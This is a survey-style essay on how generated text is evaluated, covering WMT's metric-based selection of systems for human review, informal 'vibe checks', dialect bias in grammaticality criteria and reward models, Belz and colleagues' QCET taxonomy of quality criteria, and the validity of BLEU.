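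WMT, the annual machine translation competition, openly states how it uses automatic scores to choose which systems receive human evaluation. In 2025, 36 teams entered, more than the budget for human evaluation allowed. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) describe the selection procedure in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*. For most language pairs, they ranked the systems on a combination of trained metrics and LLM judges. They first selected the eight best "constrained" systems, which had to be fairly small and use only public data and models, and then added the best of the rest until they had, typically, 18. For the systems not selected, the automatic rank is the official final result.

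This openness lets outsiders see where the selection process is weak. For translation from English into Bhojpuri, a language of northern India and Nepal, the organisers did not trust their usual metrics. They relied instead on one that counts overlapping characters and words, although they note that it has repeatedly correlated poorly with human judgement. The last system admitted on overall score had 32.4 points, and the first one excluded had 31.8. Human raters will not assess the excluded system, so their ratings cannot show whether the 0.6-point gap reflected a real difference. The organisers also warn that some teams had tuned their systems to the metrics used in the ranking, which can inflate scores. Such tuning helps a system get selected whether or not it improves the translations.

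An automatic gate is fairly safe when it removes plainly bad systems. It is riskier among good ones, because automatic metrics are less accurate for the strongest models, as Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*. They propose using the human ratings collected so far to decide which systems to rate more. Raters first judge a few outputs from every system. Each later output comes from a system drawn at random, with a probability that depends on its current rank. In the simplest version, the probability is proportional to one divided by the rank. With four systems and a stable ranking, 100 further ratings would be split roughly 48, 24, 16 and 12, from the highest-ranked system to the lowest.

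Zouhar and colleagues prove that the estimated ranking converges on the true one as ratings accumulate, provided that every system always keeps some minimum chance of selection and the order of the test items is unbiased. A metric gate breaks the first condition because a rejected system has no chance of selection, so further ratings can't correct a mistaken rejection. In simulations on WMT data, their approach ranked the leading systems better than an equal split of the same budget. However, it requires ratings to arrive one batch at a time, and its results are less certain for the lowest-ranked systems.

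### Several kinds of human evaluation

"Human evaluation" in a paper can refer to ratings by paid crowdworkers, to researchers reading their own system's output, or to what users do with a deployed product. In the survey, 56% of practitioners trusted crowdsourced evaluation, 71% trusted their own inspection and 89% trusted usage in deployment. If all 61 people answered each question, the gap between the first and last figures is about 20 people, which is large even for a sample this small.

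Crowdsourced ratings are the easiest of the three for outsiders to check, because they come with a question, a scale and a table of results. Their standing has probably not improved since 2022. Reiter notes that crowdworkers may now use language models to produce their ratings, in which case part of the human evaluation is done by an LLM that the researchers neither chose nor tested.

Practitioners place high trust in deployment, but Reiter reports that evaluations of real-world impact remain rare in the NLG literature. Usage data are also harder to interpret than the 89% might suggest. In the Microsoft survey, 30.3% of respondents said that metrics from live products give weak signals about output quality. One of van der Maden and colleagues' interviewees recalled a test session in which the engineers saw a bug but the user was delighted, because the system had done just what the user wanted.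 A thumbs-up from that user would record the delight but not the engineers' judgment that the system had a bug.

The most common unrecorded practice is practitioners reading outputs themselves. In the 2022 survey, 77% read outputs informally, and 38% of those followed a formal method, which is roughly 29% of the whole sample, or about 18 people. The other readers look at some outputs and form an impression. Teams can use that impression to decide which version to keep, which errors to work on and when a system is ready, so it may affect a paper's results more than anything in the evaluation section.

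This kind of reading is now called a "vibe check", and 12 of van der Maden and colleagues' 19 interviewees began their evaluations with one. They described what they did quite differently. One relied on gut feeling. Another used early impressions to decide what to look for, then generated a larger set of outputs under different settings and asked users to rate them. A third, building a creative writing assistant, ran the same prompt for different characters, read the lines aloud, marked each out of ten and kept everything in a large spreadsheet.

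Researchers disagree about whether something better should eventually replace such reading. Van der Maden and colleagues say that earlier work, including that of Zhou and colleagues, treats it as a problem to solve, but they themselves see it as a necessary adaptation to systems whose output varies from run to run and often has no single right answer. They would rather support it than replace it, and one of their interviewees called it "irreplaceable".

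The interviews show that practitioners depend on vibe checks, but not that vibe checks pick better systems, because nobody compared the choices teams made by impression with the choices users would have made. Impressions can mislead because developers usually know which output came from their new version, and they read only the examples they thought to try. Teams can still rely on impressions and disclose how they evaluate. Disclosure requires a record that someone else can inspect, and the writing assistant's spreadsheet provided one even though it was thoroughly subjective.

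### Standard grammar and a neutral voice

Zhou and colleagues also asked about values that practitioners build into quality criteria without presenting them as values. Of their respondents, 52% expected output to follow standard grammar and 57% expected neutrality. Some practitioners thought of good generated text as having a "neutral" voice, or no voice at all. They also tended to treat fairness as separate from measuring quality.

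Linguists use the term "standard language ideology" for a bias towards language varieties that have more prestige and authority than others. *Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language* (2024) describes how language models reinforce this bias. A single word in an evaluation question can also reinforce it.

In African American Language (AAL), a variety with its own consistent grammar, the "be" in "She be working Saturdays" marks a habit, so the sentence means that she usually works on Saturdays. A rater should mark the sentence down if asked whether it is grammatical in standard English, but give it full marks if asked whether it follows the rules of the variety it is written in.

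The definition of grammaticality can greatly affect a system's score. Suppose 100 people write to a customer service system, 20 of them in African American Language (AAL). System C answers everyone in standard English, and System D answers each person in the variety they used. Both make mistakes in 5% of their replies, by the rules of the variety used. If the evaluation defines grammaticality by variety, both systems score 95. If it defines grammaticality as standard grammar, and each AAL reply contains at least one AAL feature, System D loses all 20 of those replies and scores 76. A developer who saw only the name "grammaticality" would conclude that System D writes badly. A reply written by an AAL speaker would also lose points under this definition if it contained AAL features.

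Standard grammar can be the right requirement, for instance in a legal notice or an exercise for language learners, and not every system should imitate its users. The 2024 work on standard language ideology lists stereotyping and appropriation among the harms of AI-generated language, and an AAL speaker might well find System D's replies presumptuous. Evaluators could find this out by asking users a separate question about whether they want to be answered in their own variety. Evaluators who treat this preference as part of "grammaticality" decide it without asking users.

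Automatic scorers can also favour mainstream English over African American Language (AAL). In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models, which developers train to imitate human preferences and then use to steer a chatbot's behaviour. They used automatic rules to convert 1,843 test items from what they call White Mainstream English into AAL. The models matched the recorded preferences less often on the converted items, by four percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17. All 17 also gave higher average scores to the mainstream versions.

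The results were different for pairs of texts that people had written or translated. Six models scored the mainstream versions higher, nine scored the AAL versions higher, and two showed no significant difference. One possible explanation is that reward models give translated text lower scores. In the first set, the AAL versions were the conversions, and AAL speakers rated the naturalness of one conversion method at only about 3 out of 5. In the second set, most of the AAL texts were original posts and the mainstream versions were the translations. The results are good evidence that changing the dialect alone can affect a score, but weaker evidence that it always lowers the scores of AAL texts.

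Metrics that compare output with a reference count a correct dialect word as an error if it does not appear in the reference. *Natural Language Processing for Dialects of a Language* (2024) cites work by Sun and colleagues on metrics that tolerate dialect variation. *Assessing Thai Dialect Performance in LLMs with Automatic Benchmarks and Human Evaluation* (2025) instead uses native speakers of the local dialects as raters. They score the dialect words for correctness and naturalness at 0, 0.5 or 1, and accept different spellings if the pronunciation is the same. Unlike most definitions of fluency, this one specifies whose language is the standard.

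Even the survey by Zhou and colleagues includes the assumption, since one of its questions defined naturalness with reference to a "native speaker". Native English speakers in Lagos, Glasgow and Atlanta would disagree about which sentences sound natural. *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (2026) reports one scholar's observation that ChatGPT often returns to American norms after a request for standard British English. Raters in Leeds would probably notice the change, though raters in Ohio might not.

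Neutrality of voice raises the same difficulty, because people rarely notice a voice that resembles their own. One of van der Maden and colleagues' interviewees had given a chatbot to a young Black woman, who found it patronising. This surprised the team, who hadn't found it patronising themselves. If the team had rated the chatbot, they would have judged it neutral.

This is also why it is a mistake to treat fairness as separate work. A fairness team might check a finished system for slurs and stereotypes while the quality team checks its grammar. Neither would examine whether the grammar question was fair, and by then developers might already have used the grammar scores to choose which system to finish.

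### The recommendations

*Deconstructing NLG Evaluation* asks practitioners to disclose three things and to justify a fourth, and it asks the research community to change a fifth:

- Disclose how they conceptualise their quality criteria.
- Disclose how they carry out manual analysis of outputs, and how it shapes their decisions.
- Disclose whether one evaluation gates another.
- Justify the use of a large set of metrics.
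- Change the publication incentives that encourage poor evaluation practices.

The news developers could meet the first four in a short paragraph. They would give their definition of coherence and say they expect standard British spelling because their style guide requires it. They would add that two developers read 30 summaries from each of ten versions, knowing which version each came from, dropped four versions for inventing quotations, and then used ROUGE to cut the remaining six to three. They would also explain that they report a second metric alongside ROUGE because an earlier version had scored well on ROUGE by copying whole sentences. This paragraph would let a reader object that the developers weren't blind to the versions, or that the ROUGE step may have removed the best one, though it wouldn't improve the evaluation itself.

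Such a paragraph takes little effort to write if someone took notes at the time, but many teams don't take any. Only six of van der Maden and colleagues' interviewees described documenting or sharing their evaluation practices, and one said that "people are not used to documenting things". Reconstructing the reasons months later, when the paper is due, is harder and less honest.

Incentives are a bigger obstacle, because an individual team can't change them. A researcher who admits to a gate or an informal reading gives reviewers something to criticise, while a competitor who stays silent does not. In 2026 Reiter still described pressure to publish many papers, and reviewers with limited interest in whether metrics are valid or experiments rigorous. In his view, these together encourage "quick and dirty" evaluation, though this is one experienced researcher's judgement rather than a measurement.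 Gehrmann and colleagues responded to the call for disclosure by proposing reports that state the assumptions and constraints behind an evaluation.

### Which findings later studies have rechecked

None of the later studies asked a comparable group the 2022 questions, so they can't show change over time. The best-supported finding is that people rely heavily on reading outputs themselves. Twelve of the 19 interviewees used vibe checks, 76.6% of the Microsoft respondents reported manual effort in testing, and 82% of the 51 volunteers surveyed by Itzhak and colleagues said they had vibe-tested a model. The last figure is the weakest evidence because the volunteers came from social media, nearly all used AI tools every day, and the definition of vibe-testing covered almost any attempt to judge a model with one's own prompts.

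These numbers are not always cited accurately. Van der Maden and colleagues write that Microsoft teams spend 76.6% of their effort on manual testing and that only 36.3% have proper evaluation mechanisms. In the original paper, 76.6% is a share of respondents, and 36.3% is the share who reported that teams lack proper mechanisms or use them inconsistently.

Later interviews also support the finding that practitioners confuse criteria with metrics, and the Microsoft survey supports the finding that they use metrics of doubtful fit. The evidence is mixed on whether they still take the kitchen-sink approach of using many metrics. The 2025 interviewees preferred fewer metrics, but they were building products, while van der Maden and colleagues describe the 2022 sample as mainly academic. Among the 2023 papers that Schmidtová and colleagues examined, those with automatic metrics used between six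 and seven on average, so researchers may well have kept the habit.

No one has rechecked what share of teams gate human evaluation. The practice continues at WMT, a prominent competition that is unusual in declaring it. Since 2022, teams have also been able to use LLM judges as a new kind of gate. Some of the Microsoft teams had a language model judge the outputs first and then asked people to verify its verdicts. If those people mostly look at what the model flagged, they will miss the errors it did not flag.

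The trust figures, the share of informal readers who follow a formal method, and the proportions who expect standard grammar or neutrality still come from the 61 people who answered in 2022. The later work on dialects documents what happens when an evaluation assumes a standard variety, but evaluators were not asked whether they assume one. The 2022 respondents worked mainly on English, so it is unknown whether people who evaluate text in Arabic or Thai, where everyday speech can differ greatly from the written standard, would answer the same way.

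## Separating what is judged from how it is judged

To compare two teams' results, readers need to know what choices each team made and which of those choices have to match. Most readers would expect two studies of readability to favour the same system even if the raters and rating scales differed. They would have no reason to expect this if the raters in one study judged how easy the texts were to read and those in the other judged how grammatical they were.

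Belz and colleagues sorted these choices into three groups in *Disentangling the Properties of Human Evaluation Methods*, the 2020 paper that also collected the conflicting definitions of coherence:

- The *quality criterion* is the aspect of quality that the evaluation sets out to assess.
- The *evaluation mode* consists of three broad choices about how to assess it, such as whether raters see one system's output at a time or several side by side.
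- The *experimental design* is everything else that someone would need to know to run the evaluation, including the number of raters, the scale and the exact question.

They combine in two steps:

quality criterion + evaluation mode = evaluation measure

evaluation measure + experimental design = evaluation method

The news developers' criterion is coherence. Asking people for their opinion of one summary at a time would be a measure, and using three raters, 100 summaries and a scale from 1 to 5 would be a method. The developers could replace all three raters without changing the measure. If they instead asked which of two summaries is more coherent, they would change the measure but not the criterion.

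Researchers often describe the procedure when they mean to define the criterion. Allman and colleagues (2012) evaluated the "productivity" of translation software by comparing how much text a translator could translate in a given time with how much of the software's output the same person could edit. Belz and colleagues argue that the criterion behind this procedure is the overall quality of the translations, because better translations take less time to correct. If so, the results should resemble those of other evaluations of translation quality, but readers could not tell this from the name "productivity".

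### The three properties of a criterion

Belz and colleagues classify a criterion by the type of quality, the aspect of the output and the frame of reference. Each property has three possible values.

The type of quality can be correctness, goodness or a feature. For a correctness criterion, one can state in advance what a perfect output would be. For example, a text is perfectly grammatical if it contains no grammatical errors. For a goodness criterion, one can only say which of two outputs is better. Even a text with no awkward phrases might be more fluent with a different word. For a feature, the preferred direction depends on the purpose, so humour is welcome in a story but not in a nursing report. An unusual purpose can also change a criterion's type. A reviewer of the 2020 paper pointed out that an expressionist poem might be better for being less fluent, which would make fluency a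 feature.

The aspect of a text being judged can be its form, its content or both. Grammaticality concerns only form, since a grammatical sentence can be nonsense. Preservation of meaning concerns only content, since two sentences with different wording can mean the same thing. Clarity concerns both, because clumsy wording and muddled ideas can each make a text unclear.

The frame of reference is what the evaluator compares the output with. Some judgments need none, such as how poetic a text is. Others depend on the system's input, such as whether a generated question can be answered from the passage it was based on. The frame of reference can also be something outside the system, such as a source of real-world knowledge or a user's performance on a task.

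Three properties with three values each give 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 groups. The table shows where Belz and colleagues placed six published evaluations.

| Name in the paper | Question or measurement | Type | Aspect | Frame of reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | Is the poem grammatical and well-formed? | Correctness | Form | None |
| Fluency | How fluent is the question? | Goodness | Form | None |
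| Coherence | Does the question fit the previous ones? | Goodness | Content | External |
| Usefulness | How useful was the manual for the task? | Goodness | Both | External |
| Task success | Did the user find the information they needed? | Goodness | Both | External |
| Text complexity | How complex do readers find the text? | Feature | Both | None |

The two evaluations of fluency belong to different groups, so there is no reason to expect them to agree. Usefulness and task success belong to the same group but differ in mode, because the researchers asked for users' opinions to measure usefulness and checked users' answers to measure task success.

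Evaluations in the same group may assess different criteria. For example, leaving out a fact from the input and adding an invented one are both errors of content relative to the input, but a summariser might omit few facts and invent many. In 2020 Belz and colleagues left open whether 27 criteria, adapted to each task, would be enough. They thought these might be enough for correctness and goodness, but that researchers could add new features almost without limit.

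### Modes and design properties

The evaluation mode comes from three two-way choices:

- *Subjective or objective.* Ratings, opinions and preferences are subjective. Counts and other measurements, such as mouse clicks, are objective.
- *Absolute or relative.* Evaluators see the output of one system, or of several systems in parallel.
- *Intrinsic or extrinsic.* An extrinsic evaluation measures the effect of the output on something outside the system, such as a user's performance at a task. An intrinsic evaluation does not.

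These choices give eight combinations, and in principle researchers can use any of them to evaluate any criterion. Asking people for their opinions is a natural way to judge a chatbot's friendliness, but researchers could also count friendly words. Belz and colleagues assign the same criterion properties to an evaluation that asked people how easy a text was to read and to one that timed their reading.

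The experimental design has 12 properties. Two cover the number of outputs and how the researchers selected them. Three cover the number of evaluators, what kind of people they are and how the researchers recruited them. Three more cover the rating scale's size, its possible values and how researchers present it to evaluators. The others are the statistical method, the form of the response, the information given to evaluators, and the conditions, such as a laboratory or a crowdsourcing site. Belz and colleagues left design out of their example classifications because very few papers reported much of it.

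The 18 properties together make it possible to say how closely a repeat study follows the original. Belz and colleagues suggest three degrees of reproducibility, all of which keep the criterion fixed:

| Degree | Criterion | Mode | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Same | Same | Same |
| Second | Same | Same | May differ |
| Third | Same | May differ | May differ |

Suppose the news developers' new version wins with their own three raters, wins again with three different raters, and then loses when readers choose between two summaries. Changing the raters did not change the outcome, so the developers should examine whether the switch from absolute to relative judgements explains the loss.

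### When two evaluations should agree

In the 2025 paper on their taxonomy, Belz and colleagues illustrate the approach with two studies that timed people at a task.

The first comes from Qu and Green's 2002 paper, *A Constraint-Based Approach for Cooperative Information-Seeking Dialogue*. They tested COMIX, a prototype for searching a database of 8,457 flights. When no flight met all the requirements a user had entered in a form, one version of COMIX suggested which requirement to relax, while the other left the user to work it out. Eight people used both versions for one-way and round trips, and eight more did so for round trips only. On round trips, the version with suggestions reduced the average completion time by about 14%.

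In *Evaluating Web Search Using Task Completion Time*, Xu and Mease (2009) compared two search algorithms, A and B. They paid 150 participants to describe something they had recently struggled to find online, and selected 100 of these tasks. They then divided another 200 participants between the two algorithms, and 176 of them attempted tasks. Xu and Mease estimated that the same person would take 17% longer to complete the same task with B than with A, with a 95% confidence interval of 4% to 33%.

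To identify the criterion, Belz and colleagues ask what would make one system better than another in the evaluation. They disregard everything that belongs to mode or design, including the number of users, the source of the tasks and the use of forms or search terms. In both studies, a better system lets users complete a task more quickly, so Belz and colleagues assign both to a criterion they call Task Completion Speed. The studies also have the same modes. Both are objective and extrinsic, and both are absolute because each person worked with one system at a time.

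Their description of the flight study mistakenly says that it involved one system and eight users who talked to it. Qu and Green compared two versions, tested 16 people and used forms. The corrections don't affect the criterion, because these details concern the design or the system itself.

The 14% and the 17% are not comparable, even though they share a criterion, because the systems and tasks were different. Belz and colleagues have the narrower expectation that two well-designed evaluations of the same pair of systems should usually agree on which is better if they use the same criterion, task and data. The two studies cannot test this because no pair of systems was evaluated in both.

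The condition about the task matters because Qu and Green would have found no winner if they had tested only one-way trips, even with the same criterion, mode and systems. On those trips, they found no significant difference between the two versions on any measure. The trips were easier, and the researchers recorded only 16 dialogues per version instead of 32, so they could have missed a small difference.

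Instructions to participants can also affect what "completing" a task means. Xu and Mease told people to search until they believed they had found the answer or thought a typical user would give up. An algorithm that made people give up early could therefore score well. As a check, Xu and Mease asked participants after each task how satisfied they were. Participants tended to be less satisfied when a task took longer (a correlation of −0.42 across 5,756 attempts). When a task took longer with B than with A, B's users also tended to be less satisfied than A's (−0.44). For these tasks, speed was a reasonable sign of quality. In the flight study, the faster version also produced more correct answers, but users were not significantly more satisfied with it.

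It is debatable whether speed is the criterion in these studies or only a way of assessing one. Xu and Mease set out to measure the quality of a search algorithm and used time as evidence of it. On that view, time is part of how quality is judged, as Belz and colleagues argued in 2020 about the translators' productivity. In 2025, however, they treated speed as the criterion itself. If the criterion is speed, the results should agree with those of other studies that time users. If it is the system's usefulness, they should also agree with those of studies that ask users for their opinion, although the satisfaction ratings from the flight study suggest that they might not.

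### A standard list of criteria

In their 2020 classification paper, Belz and colleagues did not propose standard names and definitions because they thought wide adoption was unrealistic in a field used to tailor-made evaluations. By 2025 they saw standardization as the only way to solve the problem, and published the Quality Criteria for Evaluation Taxonomy (QCET).

The list started with the 71 criteria from the survey of 20 years of human evaluation. Belz and colleagues then added criteria that seemed logically missing or that they knew from the field, keeping only those for which they found an evaluation in the literature that had used them. This brought the total to 92. Finally, their two surveys, each of 60 recent papers, brought the total to 111. Nearly all of the criteria added at this stage came from automatic metrics, which QCET covers along with human evaluation. It also covers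 language-processing systems that don't generate text.

The taxonomy keeps the three properties of a criterion but puts the frame of reference first. There are now four frames:

- *The output alone.* Raters need only the text to judge its fluency.
- *The input.* Raters need the original sentence to judge whether a paraphrase preserves its meaning.
- *Target outputs.* BLEU compares a translation with reference translations.
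- *Something outside the system.* To measure how quickly people complete a task, researchers need users and a task.

In 2020, target outputs had no category of their own. Under each frame, criteria are divided first by type of quality and then by whether they assess form, content or the output as a whole. The target-output branch has no features, which leaves 33 possible groups.

Every definition begins with the words "A better system" and follows one of 16 templates. For grammaticality, a better system produces texts with fewer grammatical errors, and for coherence, outputs whose content hangs together better. Definitions of features leave the direction open, so a better system on formality produces outputs that are either more formal or less formal. Each entry also has a published example and two sample questions for raters, and many have explanatory notes. The two questions for spelling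 accuracy use the same criterion in different modes. In the relative mode, raters are asked which of several texts has the fewest spelling errors, and in the absolute mode, to what degree a single text is free of them.

Definitions in this form make it easier to notice when a criterion's name covers more than the evaluation measures. The news developers defined coherence as how well a new reader can tell how each sentence relates to the one before. The closest QCET criterion is Cohesiveness, which is how well the elements of the content are linked. Belz and colleagues describe it as necessary but not sufficient for coherence. A summary could link every sentence smoothly to the last and still present events in a confusing order. QCET covers order under another criterion, Wellorderedness. The developers could rename their criterion or add a question about order.

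### Mapping an existing evaluation

The taxonomy's first use is to establish what an existing evaluation assessed. Belz and colleagues recommend collecting the name and definition of the quality assessed, along with the question put to raters. If these conflict, the question takes priority, because it is what the raters answered.

Their worked example is a study by Novikova, Dušek and Rieser (2018), who had people rate the "naturalness" of short texts generated from data. The researchers gave no definition, but asked: "Could the utterance have been produced by a native speaker?" Raters saw the input data and two systems' outputs side by side, and scored each output on a 6-point scale. The mapping proceeds in five steps:

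1. The question mentions neither the input nor the other system's output, so the frame of reference is the output alone.
2. It does not mention errors, and nobody could specify what a maximally native-like text would be, so the type is not correctness. More native-like is always better on this scale, so it is not a feature either. That leaves goodness.
3. The question does not single out form or content, so it concerns the output as a whole.
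4. Among the criteria in that group, Humanlikeness fits.
5. Under Humanlikeness there is a more specific criterion, Native Speaker Likeness, which fits better.

QCET defines "naturalness" as how natural an output is in a given context, so assessing it requires an external frame of reference. For example, a native speaker could easily ask whether someone's bank account is overdrawn, but the question would be out of place in the middle of cooking instructions.

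The question does not fully determine what raters judge, although giving it priority is sensible. Novikova and colleagues' raters could see the input, and Belz and colleagues acknowledge that this may have affected the scores. If some raters marked down a fluent sentence because it left out part of the input, they judged it against the input even though the question did not mention it.

The steps also leave more room for judgement than the example suggests. The news developers ask raters to count breaks between sentences. A summary with no breaks would be perfect by their definition, which makes this a correctness criterion, but QCET lists Cohesiveness under goodness. Goodness would fit if the developers asked for an overall rating of how well the sentences connect. The choice between counting and rating is supposed to affect only how a criterion is assessed, but here it also affects how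 the criterion is classified.

The group's classifications are not always consistent. Pan and colleagues' definition of fluency required a question to follow the grammar and accord with correct logic. Belz and colleagues found three criteria in this definition in 2020 but two in 2025, when they called the one about logic "coherence" in one passage and "logicality" in another. QCET covers logical soundness in the notes to a different entry, Semantic Correctness. The 2020 paper also assigned no frame of reference to an evaluation that asked how much a sentence simplified the input. The shorter 2025 paper by Belz and colleagues gives coherence as an example of a criterion for the output as a whole but lists it under content.

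These slips matter because the taxonomy only works if people choose the same entry for the same evaluation. In the survey that produced the first 71 criteria, the annotators mostly disagreed on the criterion. In 2024 Belz and colleagues released an interactive tool with decision support, which may help. Neither 2025 paper reports a test of how often several people choose the same entry when given the same evaluations.

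### Designing a new evaluation

The second use is to choose criteria for a new evaluation. Belz and colleagues describe a company that wants to turn long descriptions of holiday accommodation into short highlights and needs to know which of two systems is better. A higher BLEU score would only show that a system's highlights are more similar to a particular set of reference texts. The company decides that a better system would produce better language, cover the main selling points better, make fewer mistakes and come closer to a target length.

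"Cover the main selling points better" contains three requirements. The highlights should include the most important points, leave out anything that isn't a selling point, such as a long distance from the city centre, and express the points clearly. The table lists criteria the company could choose, alongside the choices of Kamath and colleagues (2024), who built and evaluated such a system.

| Requirement | Frame, type and aspect | Possible criterion | Kamath and colleagues' choice |
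|---|---|---|---|
| Good language | Output alone, correctness, form | Grammaticality | Grammaticality |
| Most important points included | Input, goodness, content | Relevance to Input | Informativeness, which covers this partly |
| Nothing that isn't a selling point | Output alone, correctness, whole | Correctness of Outputs | Not assessed separately |
| Points expressed clearly | Output alone, goodness, whole | Clarity | Clarity |
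| No mistakes or misrepresentations | Input, correctness, content | Absence of Additions and Consistency with Input | Both, under other names |
| Target length | Output alone, feature, form | Output Length | No results reported |

The company still has to decide what it values. For language, Belz and colleagues suggest Humanlikeness as an alternative to Grammaticality. A list of abrupt but grammatical sentences could score well on Grammaticality and badly on Humanlikeness, so the two criteria might favour different systems. QCET makes the choice between them explicit, but the right choice depends on what the company's customers want to read.

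The example also shows two problems in the entries. Belz and colleagues rule out Absence of Omissions because highlights are supposed to leave things out. However, their notes restrict Absence of Additions to tasks where Absence of Omissions also applies, which would rule it out here too. Using it in the example is still sensible, since a highlight should not advertise a swimming pool that doesn't exist, so the note is probably too strict. The other problem is that Output Length is defined so that a better system produces either longer or shorter outputs. The company wants outputs within a range, so it would have to extend the definition.

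Once the company has its criteria, it chooses a mode and a design for each. For Clarity, it could show raters one highlight at a time and ask how clear it is, or show them highlights from both systems and ask which is clearer. It would then decide who the raters are, how many highlights they see and how to analyse the answers.

### Checking compliance with a regulation

Belz and colleagues also propose using QCET to check whether an evaluation meets a legal requirement. Their example is the EU's AI Act, which came into force on 1 August 2024, with provisions taking effect over the following 6 to 36 months. The Act requires thorough evaluation of high-impact general-purpose models that might pose systemic risk. When they wrote in 2025, it was unclear what those evaluations would have to include. The European Commission had requested technical standards for assessing compliance, including some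 for different aspects of "accuracy".

Under their proposal, a standard would identify each required criterion by its QCET entry. A developer would design evaluations from those entries, much as the accommodation company did. The oversight body would map the developer's evaluations to QCET, as in the naturalness example, and compare the results with the entries in the standard. A company that uses another firm's system could run the same check.

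"Accuracy" shows why this could help, because a developer might use that name for at least three QCET criteria. Consistency with Input requires a summary not to conflict with the article. Relative Factual Accuracy requires it to be true according to a particular source, such as a database. Factual Truth requires it to be true of the real world. If an article reports the wrong number of deaths and the summary repeats it, the summary is consistent with its input but false. A regulator who required Factual Truth could see from the mapping that a developer had tested only Consistency with Input.

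A match would show only that the developer assessed the right criterion. The evaluation could still have used three raters and ten outputs, and the system could still have done badly. The standard would therefore also need requirements for mode, design and scores. QCET does not cover some legal requirements, because Belz and colleagues limit it to the quality of outputs. They leave bias, adherence to regulations and responsible treatment of users to a separate taxonomy that others could construct.

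They want an objective way to tell whether the required evaluation and the actual one assess the same thing. The lack of a test of agreement is therefore more serious here than in research. Two scholars who map an old paper differently can argue about it, but a developer has a reasonable complaint if one official rejects an evaluation that another would have accepted.

### Describing practice or prescribing it

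Belz and colleagues call their approach descriptive. They start with what researchers already assess, group evaluations that assess the same thing, and name each group, with the term most researchers use where possible. They compare this to descriptive grammar, which records how people speak rather than prescribing how they should.

Their main reason is that a prescriptive list would be very hard to justify objectively. It would rest at best on theory from outside the field, and at worst on individual intuition and opinion. A descriptive list is based on evidence, since every entry corresponds to something that someone has evaluated.

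This argument is strong when the purpose is to compare existing evaluations. A list of ideal criteria would have no place for a vague question that someone asked in 2012, so its results could not be mapped at all. Requiring a published example also keeps distinctions that nobody uses off the list.

The argument is weaker for designing new evaluations. A published example shows that someone assessed a criterion, but not that the criterion was worth assessing or that raters could distinguish it from similar ones. Belz and colleagues found few new criteria in their last two surveys, which they describe as strong validation of the taxonomy. This is good evidence that the taxonomy covers what researchers assess, but it is not evidence of construct validity. Such evidence would be useful because the same group reported in 2020 that ratings of supposedly different criteria correlated almost perfectly.

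Native Speaker Likeness shows the danger of preserving a weak construct. Cataloguers need the entry to record what Novikova and colleagues asked, but a team designing a new evaluation could pick it without considering which native speakers it refers to. QCET's notes on Grammaticality also refer to the judgement of native speakers without specifying a variety of the language. A warning on such entries would help designers and keep the list just as useful for older work.

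Theory from outside the field is also less of a handicap than Belz and colleagues imply. For example, Wallach and colleagues used a distinction from political science, between a background concept and a systematized one, to diagnose problems in AI benchmarks. Such theory can provide tests that a definition should pass before anyone recommends it, though it can't determine whether hotel highlights should be judged on grammar or humanlikeness.

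QCET is also less purely descriptive than Belz and colleagues suggest. To get from 71 to 92 criteria, they first worked out what ought to be on the list and then looked for examples, and one example was enough. They also prescribe how researchers should use names. Howcroft and colleagues found 15 meanings of "fluency", all of which a descriptive dictionary would list. Belz and colleagues keep one entry for Fluency and move the other uses elsewhere, and they conclude that a team that asked about grammar did not assess fluency. This is a reasonable decision because a standard name needs a single meaning.

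The QCET definition of Fluency is circular: a better system produces more fluent outputs. This follows from a rule that a definition should avoid words used in the names of other criteria. Belz and colleagues adopted the rule because researchers who explain fluency as "grammatical and readable" end up assessing grammaticality and readability. The circular definition avoids that mistake, but it is no more informative than Yu and colleagues' "judging the question fluency". Two teams could adopt it, ask raters how fluent a text is, and still get answers about different things.

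The rule doesn't require a circular definition. QCET's explanatory note describes fluency as how well a text flows, so that readers absorb it easily without being abruptly stopped, and adds that language doesn't need to be simple to be highly fluent. The description of flow doesn't name any other criterion, so it could have served as the definition. The entry for coherence shows that this works, since "hang together" explains the word without borrowing from another entry. Until the definition changes, researchers who use the Fluency entry should also give their raters the note.

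A descriptive list also needs updating as practice changes. To classify criteria from recent papers, Yang and colleagues had to add six: absence of toxic or harmful content, engagingness, absence of bias, empathy, creativity and whether a system refuses requests appropriately. The QCET group had deliberately left out bias because it had assigned it to a separate taxonomy. Belz and colleagues anticipated gaps in their sample and made the list freely extensible, but this is a drawback in a standard. Versions with 111, 114 and 117 criteria already exist, so a paper that uses QCET needs to state which version.

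## Automatic metrics and the criteria they are taken to measure

QCET classifies BLEU by its comparison of the output with a set of target texts. People who report a BLEU score seldom care about similarity to those texts for its own sake. They read the score as a sign of fluency, accuracy or overall quality. A metric's formula specifies how to compute a number but not which construct the number measures, so each of these interpretations needs evidence.

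### From a formula to a claim about quality

BLEU starts with the share of an output's words that also occur in the reference (p₁), and the corresponding shares for sequences of two, three and four words. It multiplies the geometric mean of the four shares by a brevity penalty, *BP*, which is 1 unless the output is shorter than the reference:

BLEU = *BP* × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Suppose a reference in the news developers' test set reads "The inquiry will open in March", and one system writes "The inquiry will open in May". Five of its six words match the reference, as do four of its five two-word sequences, three of its four three-word sequences and two of its three four-word sequences. The product of these fractions is one third, and its fourth root gives a score of 0.76. Another system writes "The investigation starts in March", which is correct but scores 0 because none of its three-word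 sequences match. Developers usually pool the counts over a whole test set, so one sentence without such a match does not reduce the score to 0, but the matches in the first system's sentence still raise its score.

The two sentences are about equally fluent, but the false one correctly receives the higher BLEU score because it is closer to the reference. The score of 0.76 therefore does not measure fluency or accuracy.

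BLEU could still be a useful stand-in for quality if systems that stay closer to the references also tend to write better. In *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* (2018), Reiter compared it to a surrogate endpoint in medicine. Researchers may judge an AIDS drug by its effect on the amount of virus in the body rather than on survival, but only if validation studies show that the first effect predicts the second. Reiter collected 284 correlations between BLEU and human evaluation from 34 papers and borrowed thresholds from a German institute that assesses medical treatments, under which a correlation of 0.70 to 0.85 is medium and anything above that is high. The correlations were mostly medium or high for whole translation systems, but poor for individual translations and for other kinds of generated text.

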